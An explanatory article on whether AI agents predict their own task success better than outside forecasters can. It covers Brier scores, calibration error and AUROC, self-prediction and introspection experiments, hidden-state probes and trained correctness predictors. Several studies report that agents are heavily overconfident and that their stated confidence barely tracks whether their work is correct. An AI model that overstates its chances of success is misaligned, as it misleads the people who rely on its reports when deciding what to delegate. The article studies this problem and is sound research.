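# Can AI agents forecast their own task success better than outside evaluators can?

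## What a self-forecast is and how it is scored

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps. Software around the model, called the harness, gives it tools such as a file editor or a command line and carries out the actions it chooses. Agents fail at some tasks, so the people who assign them have reason to want an estimate of the outcome. The easiest way to get one is to ask the agent. Deciding whether to trust its estimate over an outsider's is a forecasting question, and many of the methods for answering it come from meteorologists, who have long had to grade forecasts.

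Suppose a software engineer wants an agent to repair an error in a login service. The agent's estimate of its own chance of success is a self-forecast, and an estimate from any other source is an observer forecast. An observer forecast could come from a fresh instance of the same model, which has the same weights (the numbers fixed by training) but no memory of the work. It could also come from a statistical predictor that learns from past runs, where a run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, or from a colleague who reads the bug report and guesses. Both terms also cover estimates of how long the task will take, though a duration needs different scoring from a yes-or-no outcome.

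The timing of the forecast also matters. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) opens with a repair of this kind. A forecaster that has read the issue and looked through the code, but may not run anything, gives the agent a 72% chance of success. The forecast is 78% partway through the run and 92% after the forecaster sees the finished patch, but the patch fails. The three forecasts correspond to three information states: the task alone, part of the run, and the finished work. A separate instance of the agent's model makes each forecast, so these are strictly observer forecasts, though the observer is as close to the agent as one can be.

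All these forecasts aim at one quantity:

P(agent succeeds on task *t* | *I*)

The bar means "given", and *I* is whatever the forecaster has seen when it answers. Kaddour and colleagues write the quantity as P(IS), "probability that I succeed". They adapted it from P(IK), the probability that "I know". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) defined P(IK) for single questions in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They had a model answer each trivia question 30 times, with randomness in its choice of words. If 20 of the answers were right, the true P(IK) for that question was 20/30, or 0.67. They then trained an extra output on the model to predict this share from the question alone. For a companion measure, P(True), the model first proposes an answer and then assigns a probability to that answer being correct.

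P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, depended on the information in the prompt. A 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. Its P(IK) rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question.

Agent self-forecasts differ from P(IK) on quiz questions in two ways. First, P(IK) came from an added numerical output, whereas a self-forecast is stated in words, which are usually all that the people and programs using an agent see. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can be accurate in one form and inaccurate in the other. Second, an agent may take dozens of steps, and many different next steps can be reasonable, so it makes little sense to ask whether the current step is "correct".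 Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, therefore defines the target at each step as the chance that the whole run succeeds, given everything up to that point.

### Six tasks, two forecasters

Suppose an agent attempts six tasks and completes two. Its base rate, the share of tasks it completes, is one third. The agent states a probability of success for each task. An observer who knows only the base rate gives 0.33 for every task.

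| Task | Outcome | Agent's forecast | Agent's squared error | Observer's forecast | Observer's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.449 |
| 2 | success | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.449 |
| 3 | failure | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.109 |
| 4 | failure | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.109 |
| 5 | failure | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.109 |
| 6 | failure | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.109 |

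Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to successes than to failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn success has a higher forecast than a randomly drawn failure. AUROC is how often that bet wins, with ties counting as half a win. The six tasks include two successes and four failures, which make eight such pairs. The agent gave the success the higher forecast in all eight, so its AUROC is 1. The observer gave both tasks the same forecast in every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, the value for pure guessing.

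Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed success rates. A well-calibrated agent completes about 70% of the tasks to which it assigns a 70% probability. The agent here is poorly calibrated, since its forecasts add up to 4.2 expected successes and it completes only two tasks. Its mean forecast is 0.70 against a base rate of 0.33, and the difference, 0.37, is its overconfidence.

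Expected calibration error, or ECE, looks at the same problem in finer grain. It sorts the forecasts into bins, takes the gap between mean forecast and success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of forecasts in it:

ECE = Σ (share of forecasts in bin) × |success rate in bin − mean forecast in bin|

With ten bins of equal width, the agent's ECE is 0.47. With a single bin it is 0.37, because the agent's underestimates on its two successes partly offset its overestimates on the failures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that ECE depends on the choice of bins and, more seriously, that a forecaster can push it towards zero just by always stating the average success rate, as the observer in the table does. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, so adding the same amount to every forecast leaves it unchanged, however inaccurate the forecasts become.

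The Brier score takes in both properties. It is the mean squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (forecast − outcome)²

The agent scores 0.273 and the observer 0.222. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting where language models succeed, gives the general rule that a forecaster who always states the base rate *q* scores *q*(1 − *q*). The observer's score follows from this rule with *q* at one third. The same approach would score 0.25 if *q* were one half and 0.09 if it were one tenth, so a Brier score means little without knowing how often the agent succeeds.

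A forecaster gets its best expected Brier score by stating the probability it actually believes, which is not true of the ECE. If the true chance of success is *p* and the forecaster states *c*, the expected squared error is *p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*², which equals *p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)². The forecast does not affect the first term, and the second is zero only when *c* equals *p*. This incentive is why Hathidara could use one minus the squared gap as a training reward.

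Which forecaster did better depends on what the engineer needs. For picking two of the six tasks to delegate, the agent's ranking is perfect and the observer's is useless. But the observer correctly predicts how many of the six will be finished, while the agent's prediction is off by more than a factor of two. The measure therefore has to fit how the forecast will be used and how much harm a wrong forecast would do.

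### What recalibration can and cannot repair

The observer's lead on the Brier score is also fragile. Recalibration means adjusting a forecaster's probabilities with a correction learned from earlier outcomes. A crude correction is to subtract the agent's overconfidence, 0.37, from each of its forecasts. They become roughly 0.53 and 0.43 for the successes and 0.33, 0.33, 0.23 and 0.13 for the failures.

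| Forecaster | Overconfidence | ECE (ten bins) | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0.37 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.273 |
| Observer | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.222 |
| Agent after subtracting 0.37 | 0 | 0.34 | 1 | 0.139 |

The agent now has a much better Brier score than the observer. This kind of correction can't help the observer, because it can only change the observer's constant forecast to another constant.

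Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, reviews the identity behind this reversal, which goes back to work on weather forecasts in the 1960s and 1970s:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score from always forecasting the base rate. Discrimination is how much the forecasts would improve on that score after an ideal correction, and miscalibration is how much worse they score without the correction. The observer's score breaks down as 0 − 0 + 0.222. The agent's is 0.273 − 0.222 + 0.222, since the ideal correction for these six tasks would change forecasts of 0.8 and 0.9 to 1 and all lower forecasts to 0. Six tasks are far too few to establish such a rule, because forecasts in random order would rank both successes highest one time in fifteen.

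Larger samples also leave considerable uncertainty. On 100 coding tasks, Kaddour and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.62 for one model's forecasts, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.75. Their results also show that well-calibrated forecasts can still barely distinguish good patches from bad ones. Coding agents in the study were heavily overconfident, and GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts on finished patches had an ECE of 0.42. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated probabilities to outcomes, reduced it to 0.01. But a rising curve doesn't change the order of the forecasts, so their AUROC remained 0.58.

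Correcting a forecast's calibration crudely can make the forecast worse. Resin re-examined a method that replaces each probability with the observed frequency in its bin, applied to programs that classify small photographs. On one standard image set, the miscalibration term fell from 0.063 to 0.009 (in hundredths), but the Brier score more than doubled and accuracy dropped from 95% to 89%, because binning erased differences among the original probabilities. Isotonic regression, which fits the best curve that never falls, did much better, and a smoothed version improved calibration with no loss of discrimination. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) states more generally that correcting a forecast afterwards improves only its reliability and cannot recover information the forecast never contained. Discrimination is therefore harder for agents and observers to achieve than calibration,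 because anyone with a record of past outcomes can correct much of an agent's overconfidence.

A forecaster can reach a high AUROC without foresight, by noticing that some tasks are easy, that the current attempt is going well, or merely that the run is near its end. Hathidara separates these explanations by restricting which forecasts are compared. Comparing average forecasts between tasks tests for knowledge of difficulty. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task controls for difficulty, and comparing them at the same step controls for position in the run. These restrictions matter because, in three simulated environments, a predictor that saw only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached AUROCs between 0.787 and 0.855 when all steps were pooled. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), adds that AUROC also depends on how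 well the agent performs the tasks. One agent can therefore have a higher AUROC than another without being better at judging itself.

### Who forecasts, and what they have seen

In the formula, the agent's chance of success depends on the agent, the task and the available information, but not on who makes the forecast. Two ideal forecasters with the same information would therefore give the same probability. When real forecasters disagree, either one uses the information better or one has information the other lacks.

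Everyday comparisons combine differences in who is forecasting with differences in what they have seen. Suppose the agent has just finished the login repair and gives it a 92% chance of success, while a colleague who has read only the bug report gives it 60%. If the patch fails, the colleague's forecast was more accurate, but we can't tell whether that was because of the forecaster or the information. A fair comparison has to vary the two separately, by testing different forecasters in the same information state and the same forecaster in different ones.

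Kaddour and colleagues vary the forecaster's information and keep the model fixed. So does *rTaste* (2026), which asked research agents to forecast the results of experiments they had designed. A reader running on the same model, given only the source paper and the short written plans, had about the same Brier score. The agents had read and searched far more, but this did not measurably improve their accuracy.

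Comparing forecasts from an agent and an outsider who have the same information tests whether the agent has privileged access, meaning information about its own chances that it can use and an observer cannot. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, require that a self-report depend on internal states beyond what the input alone provides. If an outsider could reach the same answer from the same input, the agent's success at forecasting is not evidence of privileged access. The outsider must therefore receive everything the agent received, including the record of the run if the agent has one. Whether that record is labeled as the agent's own can also matter. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that chat models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own output than when it is presented as a user's.

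Kadavath and colleagues tried an early version of this test in 2022 because they worried that P(IK) might measure only how hard a question is in general. They took two models of the same design and size, trained on different text, and compared their P(IK) on questions that only one of them answered correctly. On the questions only model A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On those only B got right, B's was 0.477 and A's was 0.408. The model that answered correctly did have the higher average each time, but only by five to seven percentage points, even though the questions were picked because the models differed. On the many questions where two models succeed or fail together, an observer model can forecast the other's success well just by estimating its own.

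The last problem is that an outside forecaster may do better only because it is better at the task. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained two models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to predict their own and each other's correctness on a broad multiple-choice exam. When the forecasters could see the answers, Qwen predicted Llama's results better than Llama did. This doesn't show that Llama lacked self-knowledge, because Qwen was better at the exam (83.5% correct against 78.3%), and a forecaster that knows the right answer can mark someone else's. With the answers hidden, Qwen's advantage disappeared and the two models predicted Llama's results about equally well. In the login repair, likewise, a stronger model might spot the faulty line in the patch and forecast failure. That would show its greater knowledge of login services, but not whether the agent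 had any private sense of its own chances.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) counts a process as introspection only if it yields more reliable information about the system's internal states than a third party could get with the same amount of computation or less. A system can therefore meet this definition even if an observer using more computation predicts it better. Conversely, a strong agent may beat a weak observer without having any private information. *Looking Inward* (2024) guarded against this by training each model in a pair to predict both itself and the other, so that one model's greater ability could not explain a self-prediction advantage in both.

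None of this matters much to an engineer who only wants the best forecast, and she should use whichever forecaster scores best. It does matter for explaining the score, on which researchers hold three views. The experiments in *Looking Inward* support the view that an agent predicts its own success best because it has information about itself that other models lack. Xiao and colleagues argue that an outside model predicts just as well, since a model generally judges its own answers no better than an unrelated model does. The third view is that forecasting is a skill that both agents and observers can learn from past outcomes. Xiao and colleagues also hold this view, and Hathidara's training method applies it.

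## The view that an agent knows its own chances best

The case for asking the agent is that its forecast could draw on its own hidden states. These are the lists of numbers that a language model computes in its layers as it reads and writes, and it picks each next word from the numbers in the last layer. An outside model that reads the same task computes only its own hidden states. Suppose a user asks a model what year a minor composer died. The model will answer correctly only if it retained the date from training in a form it can retrieve. An outsider can't tell that from the question and can only judge that the composer is obscure. But if the retrieval fails, the failure occurs in the model's own hidden states, so the model could in principle use it in its forecast.

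An agent working on the login repair has more information about its chances than an outside evaluator does. It may have reasoned at length in text that the user never sees, tried and abandoned two fixes, and settled on a third because it found nothing better. A second model could attempt the same repair, but its result would mainly be evidence of its own ability. On this view, an outsider could match the agent's forecast only by having the same information, which someone who sees only the bug report and the finished patch does not have.

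### Predicting its own behavior

In 2024 *Looking Inward* tested a simpler version of the claim on models that are now several generations old. A model had to predict a property of the answer it would give to a hypothetical prompt, such as the second character of the word it would add to a list of animals, or whether its next number in a sequence would be even or odd. Asking for a property kept the model from simply responding to the original prompt. The model also had to reply immediately, without written reasoning.

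The test uses two models, A and B. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) A on 30,000 questions about its own behavior, with the true answers supplied. They fine-tuned B on the same number and mix of questions about A, with answers taken from A's behavior after its fine-tuning, which had changed that behavior slightly. Both models then predicted A's behavior on datasets that neither had seen in training. If only a record of past behavior mattered, B should predict A as well as A does, and a more capable B should do better.

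Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o each predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap.

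In the most telling check, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behavior by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but gave it no new training on questions about itself. Its self-predictions then matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. If the model had only memorized facts about itself, its predictions should have matched the old behavior more often.

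*Looking Inward* suggests that models predict their own behavior through self-simulation, in which the model works out its answer internally and then reports the property it was asked about. This would also explain why the models did no better than guessing the most common response when asked about the sentiment of a movie review they would write, the main character of a story, or the length of a reply. One pass through the network is apparently enough to anticipate a word but not a page of text. An agent's run also depends on what its tools return, so self-simulation is unlikely to predict it well.

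Self-prediction also gave no advantage in forecasting whether a user's doubts would sway a model's answer. Llama predicted its own reactions with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. A footnote in the paper describes what may be the larger problem for forecasting success. The second character of an answer depends only on the model, but correctness also depends on the truth, which the model can't access directly. A model could therefore predict its answer exactly and still not know that the answer is wrong.

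Later work disputes what the self-prediction advantage means. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that two models with different training data may differ in ways that favor self-prediction without any introspection, and that the advantage appeared only after fine-tuning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. It cites experiments in which a model's judgments of whether sentences were grammatical tracked its own sentence probabilities no better than those of other models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes models' advantage in predicting themselves to their access to their own learned abstractions, but doesn't take this as proof that they are aware of their own processing. A user who wants a forecast doesn't need to know whether models have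 that awareness, because an accurate self-simulation would serve just as well.

The replications matter more, and their results conflict. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found that models explained themselves better than other models did on three tasks, including predicting whether removing a hint from a prompt would change the model's answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, widened that task to thousands of naturally occurring behaviors and many kinds of prompt edit. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 examples each, once to predict their own behavior and once to predict the other's. Neither model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. Li and colleagues had used the same two models, so the choice of models can't explain the difference. Karvonen and colleagues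 suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that on a broad task both models were still learning the target's general habits and hadn't reached the point where private information about themselves would help.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests where an advantage might come from. They took directions in the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, fed them to several models, and trained each model to describe the kind of text that activates a given direction. All the models received the same internal information, and a judge scored their descriptions out of 100. Llama-3.1-8B got 76.2, Qwen3-8B got 70.3, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B got 63.9. But two close relatives of the target, Llama-3-8B and the version of Llama-3.1-8B tuned to follow instructions, scored 77.0 and 77.1. The 70B model rose to 74.1 when given a pre-trained translation from the target's hidden states into its own,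 but it stayed well behind when the researchers used whole hidden states instead of selected directions. The advantage seems to come from representing information internally the way the target does. A fresh instance of the agent's model represents information in exactly the same way, so results like these suggest an advantage for the agent over an unrelated model, but not over its own copy.

### Predicting correctness from hidden states

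Self-forecasts concern success, and Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested private information about success directly. They treat a hidden state as having two parts:

hidden state ≈ public part + private part

The public part is information any model could get from the question, such as its subject and apparent difficulty. The private part is specific to one model, such as whether it has retrieved a memory. The issue is whether the private part helps predict a correct answer.

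The researchers use probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's hidden states as input. A target model, such as Llama-3.1-8B, answers a set of questions, and the researchers mark each answer right or wrong. For the self-probe, they have Llama read each question again and train a probe to predict those marks from Llama's hidden states at the last word. For the outside probe, they have Qwen2.5-7B or Gemma-2-9B read the same questions and train a probe to predict Llama's marks from that model's hidden states. They also use an embedding model, which turns text into numbers without answering anything, for a further outside comparison. All of the probes work from the question alone, before any answer is written. Three of the question sets test factual recall and two test mathematics.

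On the full test sets, the self-probes had no general advantage, which fits what Xiao and colleagues found with trained models. Outside probes matched them in mathematics for all three target models, and in factual recall for all but Gemma. Gemma's hidden states were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models, so its lead seemed to come from better representations of the questions rather than from self-knowledge.

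Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding evidence of private knowledge. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. A forecaster that knows only whether Qwen will succeed on each of 1,000 factual questions could predict the same outcomes for Llama and be right about 800 times. Private knowledge of Llama could improve on that forecast only for the other 200 or so questions, and a score averaged over all 1,000 would mostly hide the improvement.

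They therefore scored the probes again on the disagreement subset, the questions that one model of a pair got right and the other got wrong. They did not retrain the probes on this subset. Llama succeeds there exactly when Qwen fails, so a newly trained outside probe could have learned to predict Llama's successes by detecting Qwen's failures.

With only the disagreements counted, the self-probe beat the best outside probe in all nine factual comparisons (three models on three question sets), by about 5%. In mathematics it had no advantage. The 5% is easy to misread. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC that the self-probe covers:

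gap closed = (self − outside) / (1 − outside)

In a rerun that added the larger Qwen3-32B to the outsiders, the self-probes of the three original models beat the outside probes by 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC. The largest gain was Gemma's on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where 0.034 was 6.8% of the remaining distance to a perfect score. That puts the outside probe at about 0.50 and the self-probe at about 0.53. The same calculation puts all nine self-probes between roughly 0.50 and 0.57, so the private signal is real but very weak. Its strength varies by layer, and at the best layer Gemma's gain on TriviaQA reached 0.081.

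The difference between factual questions and mathematics makes sense if the model's private information is mostly about memory. Which facts a model can recall depends on accidents of its training, while much of what makes a mathematical problem hard is visible in the problem. The results by layer support this reading. On factual questions, the self-probe's lead was near zero in the early layers and grew from about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network. In mathematics, no consistent lead appeared at any depth. Even on factual questions, though, much of the signal seems to come from familiarity with the question's subject. When the researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns, probes on the target's hidden states kept between 54% and 75% of their above-chance performance.

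Disagreement subsets are small, with only 142 to 216 of the 1,000 questions in one of the mathematics sets, and they consist of borderline items on which every probe does badly. They also put the outsider at a disadvantage. The two models' outcomes are opposite by construction, so any sign of Qwen's own success in its hidden states predicts the wrong result for the other model. This may exaggerate the self-probe's lead, though it is unlikely to create one if hidden states held nothing specific to each model.

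Nobody can pick out the questions on which the two models disagree beforehand, since that requires knowing how both did. The full-set result therefore applies to a user who must forecast every question, and on the full set a good outsider does about as well as the model itself. It is unknown whether coding tasks are more like recall or mathematics, because Ashuach and colleagues tested only those two, and repairing software requires both memory and reasoning.

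### What a model's explanations add

Probes bypass the model's words, but a self-forecast consists of words. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's own account of a decision holds information that another model's account lacks. In one of their tasks a model reads a patient's profile, judges whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, must then guess how the first will judge a similar patient who differs in one or two features. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

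gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, self-explanations produced between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement. To test for privileged access, the researchers replaced each self-explanation with an explanation from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The self-explanations did better than the substitutes in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with self-explanations and 31.7% with substitutes.

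This supports the view better than the probes do, because the information appeared in what the model wrote. The effect is still small. The substitutes supplied roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of it came from a sensible account of the case that any competent model could give. Some of the model's advantage may also come from reasoning it wrote out before answering, which an outsider could use if shown it. The Gemma 3 models, which don't write out such reasoning, had the smallest lead.

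Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led every predictor to the wrong guess. In one dilemma about a car that must hit one of two groups, GPT-5.2 let the car continue straight and cited a principle against taking active measures. When the genders of the two groups were swapped, it swerved. The experiment also tested how well predictors could guess a model's next answer, not how well they could guess whether that answer would be right.

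### Internal signals in working agents

Most of this evidence comes from single answers. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, looked for signs of success in agents that act over several turns. They ran three open-weight coding models, with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters, on 200 tasks in Bash (operating-system commands), 1,014 in SQL (database queries) and 971 in Python. Each run allowed up to ten turns, and automatic checks determined whether it succeeded.

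The researchers built two predictors from the hidden states. One measured how far the hidden state moved from step to step and summarized the path in 28 numbers. The other took the last layer's hidden state at the end of each action except the final "submit" command, averaged these states over the run and compressed the result to 64 numbers. It then fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability. Two comparison predictors used only the probabilities that the agent had assigned to the words it wrote. One averaged these probabilities, and the other computed 48 features from how they changed during the run. The researchers trained all four predictors on past outcomes and tested them on runs not used in training.

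| Agent and tasks | Success rate | AUROC, word probabilities | AUROC, hidden states | Brier, word probabilities | Brier, hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, Bash | 33.5% | 0.743 | 0.814 | 0.196 | 0.162 |
| Qwen 14B, SQL | 71.3% | 0.743 | 0.842 | 0.176 | 0.144 |
| Qwen 14B, Python | 51.0% | 0.655 | 0.711 | 0.231 | 0.216 |
| Qwen 7B, Bash | 30.3% | 0.575 | 0.704 | 0.216 | 0.190 |
| Qwen 7B, SQL | 67.4% | 0.800 | 0.837 | 0.164 | 0.151 |
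| Qwen 7B, Python | 47.3% | 0.684 | 0.718 | 0.222 | 0.214 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, Bash | 22.5% | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.165 | 0.162 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, SQL | 50.0% | 0.726 | 0.788 | 0.211 | 0.187 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, Python | 35.6% | 0.645 | 0.784 | 0.218 | 0.179 |

The table gives the better of the two methods of each kind. Hidden states gave the best AUROC and Brier score in all nine settings. The AUROC margin ranged from 0.029 to 0.139, and the action-based predictor on its own beat both competing methods in eight settings. For the smaller Qwen on Bash, always predicting the base rate would have given a Brier score of 0.211, better than either method that used word probabilities.

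The comparison omits the forecasters most relevant to whether an agent knows its own chances best. Mammen and colleagues didn't ask the agents to predict their own success, and they didn't test predictors based on another model's hidden states or a model that only reads the log of the run. Their predictors also use the whole run, so they evaluate nearly finished work. Because each task was run only once, the results can't show whether the predictors detect that an attempt is going well or that the task is easy.

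A smaller experiment included one of the missing comparisons. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained a probe on a model's hidden states during the first 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) of its reasoning about logic puzzles, before it had stated any answer. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for the model's word probabilities. Part of the signal concerned the attempt itself, since the probe scored a right answer above a wrong answer to the same puzzle 74% of the time, though on only 73 pairs. But a language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens predicted success about as well, so an outside evaluator could get much of the same information from the text.

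### Having the information and reporting it

A self-forecast can benefit from this information only if it reaches the agent's stated answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, describe an extreme case in which it did not. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered YES every time. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. Because the model was right exactly when the conclusion was valid, the probe also separated its right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly, although the answers themselves gave no information about which were right.

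The model went wrong in the last step, when it chose its answer. Its relative preference for YES over NO was higher for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.89, but never fell low enough to produce a NO. Shifting the threshold by a single number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and including four worked examples in the prompt did about as well. The information was also available from another model. A probe on Phi-3.5, a larger model from a different family, classified the same items with an AUROC of 0.99, presumably because Phi-3.5 is better at logic.

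Models' stated confidence also predicts their success less well than probes do. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. Their stated confidence barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, while probes on the same items reach AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes beat stated confidence in all three subject areas it tested.

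A possible reason is that the signal that tracks accuracy inside the model is largely separate from the one behind its stated confidence. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes work in which the directions for these two signals in the hidden states were nearly at right angles. In other experiments it describes, stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would later stand by its answer than of whether the answer was right.

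A model can report accurately on its hidden states without drawing on them. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B learned, from examples in its prompt, to predict labels that researchers had computed from its hidden states. A classifier that saw only the input words, before the model had processed them, did at least as well. With labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

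These gaps mean that a probe's ability to predict success doesn't establish that the agent can predict it too. They don't prove that agents are unable to report what their hidden states contain, since the models were mostly small and the self-explanation results suggest that some private information does reach the models' explanations. But a successful probe often shows that an observer with access to the weights can use a signal missing from the agent's own forecast, which is the reverse of privileged access. Mammen and colleagues estimate that their action-based predictor would add a trivial amount of computation, less than 0.05 milliseconds per action. A company that runs an open-weight agent on its own machines could attach such a predictor today, but a customer of a closed model sees only the text and has to ask the agent or judge from outside.

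## The view that an outside model predicts just as well

Much of what makes a task hard is visible in its description. Renaming a variable is easy for any current coding agent, while fixing a login fault that appears once in a thousand attempts is hard for all of them. An agent that gives itself a 98% chance of success on the first task and 60% on the second may be relying only on the two descriptions. Another model can read the same descriptions and reach similar numbers.

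An agent's chance of success depends on how hard the task is for models in general, how capable the agent is overall, and what particular strengths or gaps it has on that task. An outsider can judge general difficulty from the task and overall capability from the agent's record. Only the particular strengths and gaps could give the agent's self-forecast an advantage. People who think an outsider predicts just as well believe either that these strengths and gaps matter little, because models mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, or that models can't detect them in themselves.

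### Models trained to forecast each other

In the main experiment behind this view, Xiao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B predict their own and each other's exam results. The two models have the same number of layers and hidden states of the same size, so fine-tuning should affect them similarly. Each model answered the questions in free text, and a judge model with the answer key marked the responses. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on about 10,000 marked questions to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a named model would be right. The forecast was the probability the fine-tuned model gave to "yes". They tested the forecasts on about 3,500 other questions.

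| Target's response | Forecaster | Target | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Llama | Llama | 77.6% | 0.028 | 0.747 |
| Hidden | Qwen | Llama | 78.2% | 0.028 | 0.753 |
| Hidden | Qwen | Qwen | 83.1% | 0.029 | 0.763 |
| Hidden | Llama | Qwen | 82.8% | 0.027 | 0.732 |
| Shown | Llama | Llama | 80.7% | 0.029 | 0.788 |
| Shown | Qwen | Llama | 84.4% | 0.029 | 0.875 |
| Shown | Qwen | Qwen | 84.6% | 0.025 | 0.838 |
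| Shown | Llama | Qwen | 84.4% | 0.025 | 0.784 |

Accuracy in the table is the share of questions on which the forecast, converted to a yes or no, matched the outcome. Xiao and colleagues lead by comparing accuracies of 77.6% and 78.2%, but these are weak evidence about self-knowledge. Llama got 78.3% of the exam right, so always forecasting "yes" would have scored about the same. The AUROCs are more informative, and they show that with responses hidden, Qwen ranked Llama's likely successes about as well as Llama did.

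Qwen ranked its own successes better than Llama ranked them, by 0.031 AUROC. Qwen was also slightly better at forecasting Llama's successes, so part of that gap probably reflects Qwen's greater ability. Averaged over both targets, the self-forecasts had an AUROC of 0.755 and the outside forecasts 0.743. With 3,500 questions, the uncertainty on a single AUROC of this size is about 0.02 either way, by a standard formula. The experiment therefore rules out a large private advantage, but it could have missed one of 0.01 or 0.02.

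Showing the responses helped Qwen more, since it answered more questions correctly. Qwen then forecast Llama's results better than its own. This is probably because when Llama picks option B and Qwen would have picked C, the disagreement suggests that Llama may be wrong, but Qwen has no such signal about its own answer. A similar pattern appeared within the Gemma3 family. With responses shown, the 4-billion-parameter model predicted its own correctness with 68.7% accuracy, while the 27-billion-parameter model predicted the smaller model's correctness with 83.1% accuracy.

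Fine-tuning might have taught the outside models something they would otherwise lack, so Xiao and colleagues also tested five smaller models without fine-tuning. Four of them predicted their own correctness with AUROCs between 0.587 and 0.717. The fifth, Qwen3-8B, predicted the correctness of those four with AUROCs between 0.819 and 0.844. For someone choosing a forecaster, the model's strength mattered far more than whether it was predicting itself or another model.

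### One forecaster for many models

If a forecaster needs no special access to the model it predicts, a single forecaster should be able to predict many models. Xiao and colleagues built such a forecaster, the Generalized Correctness Model, by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the combined exam records of eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. It takes a question, a response and the name of the model that wrote the response, and estimates the probability that the response is correct.

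| Target | Forecaster | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Itself, untrained | 79.8% | 0.200 | 0.584 |
| Llama3-70B | Itself, trained on its own record | 80.7% | 0.029 | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | General forecaster | 82.2% | 0.025 | 0.849 |
| Phi-3-mini | Itself, untrained | 68.2% | 0.042 | 0.643 |
| Phi-3-mini | Qwen3-8B trained on Phi's record | 78.7% | 0.026 | 0.853 |
| Phi-3-mini | General forecaster | 80.0% | 0.017 | 0.876 |
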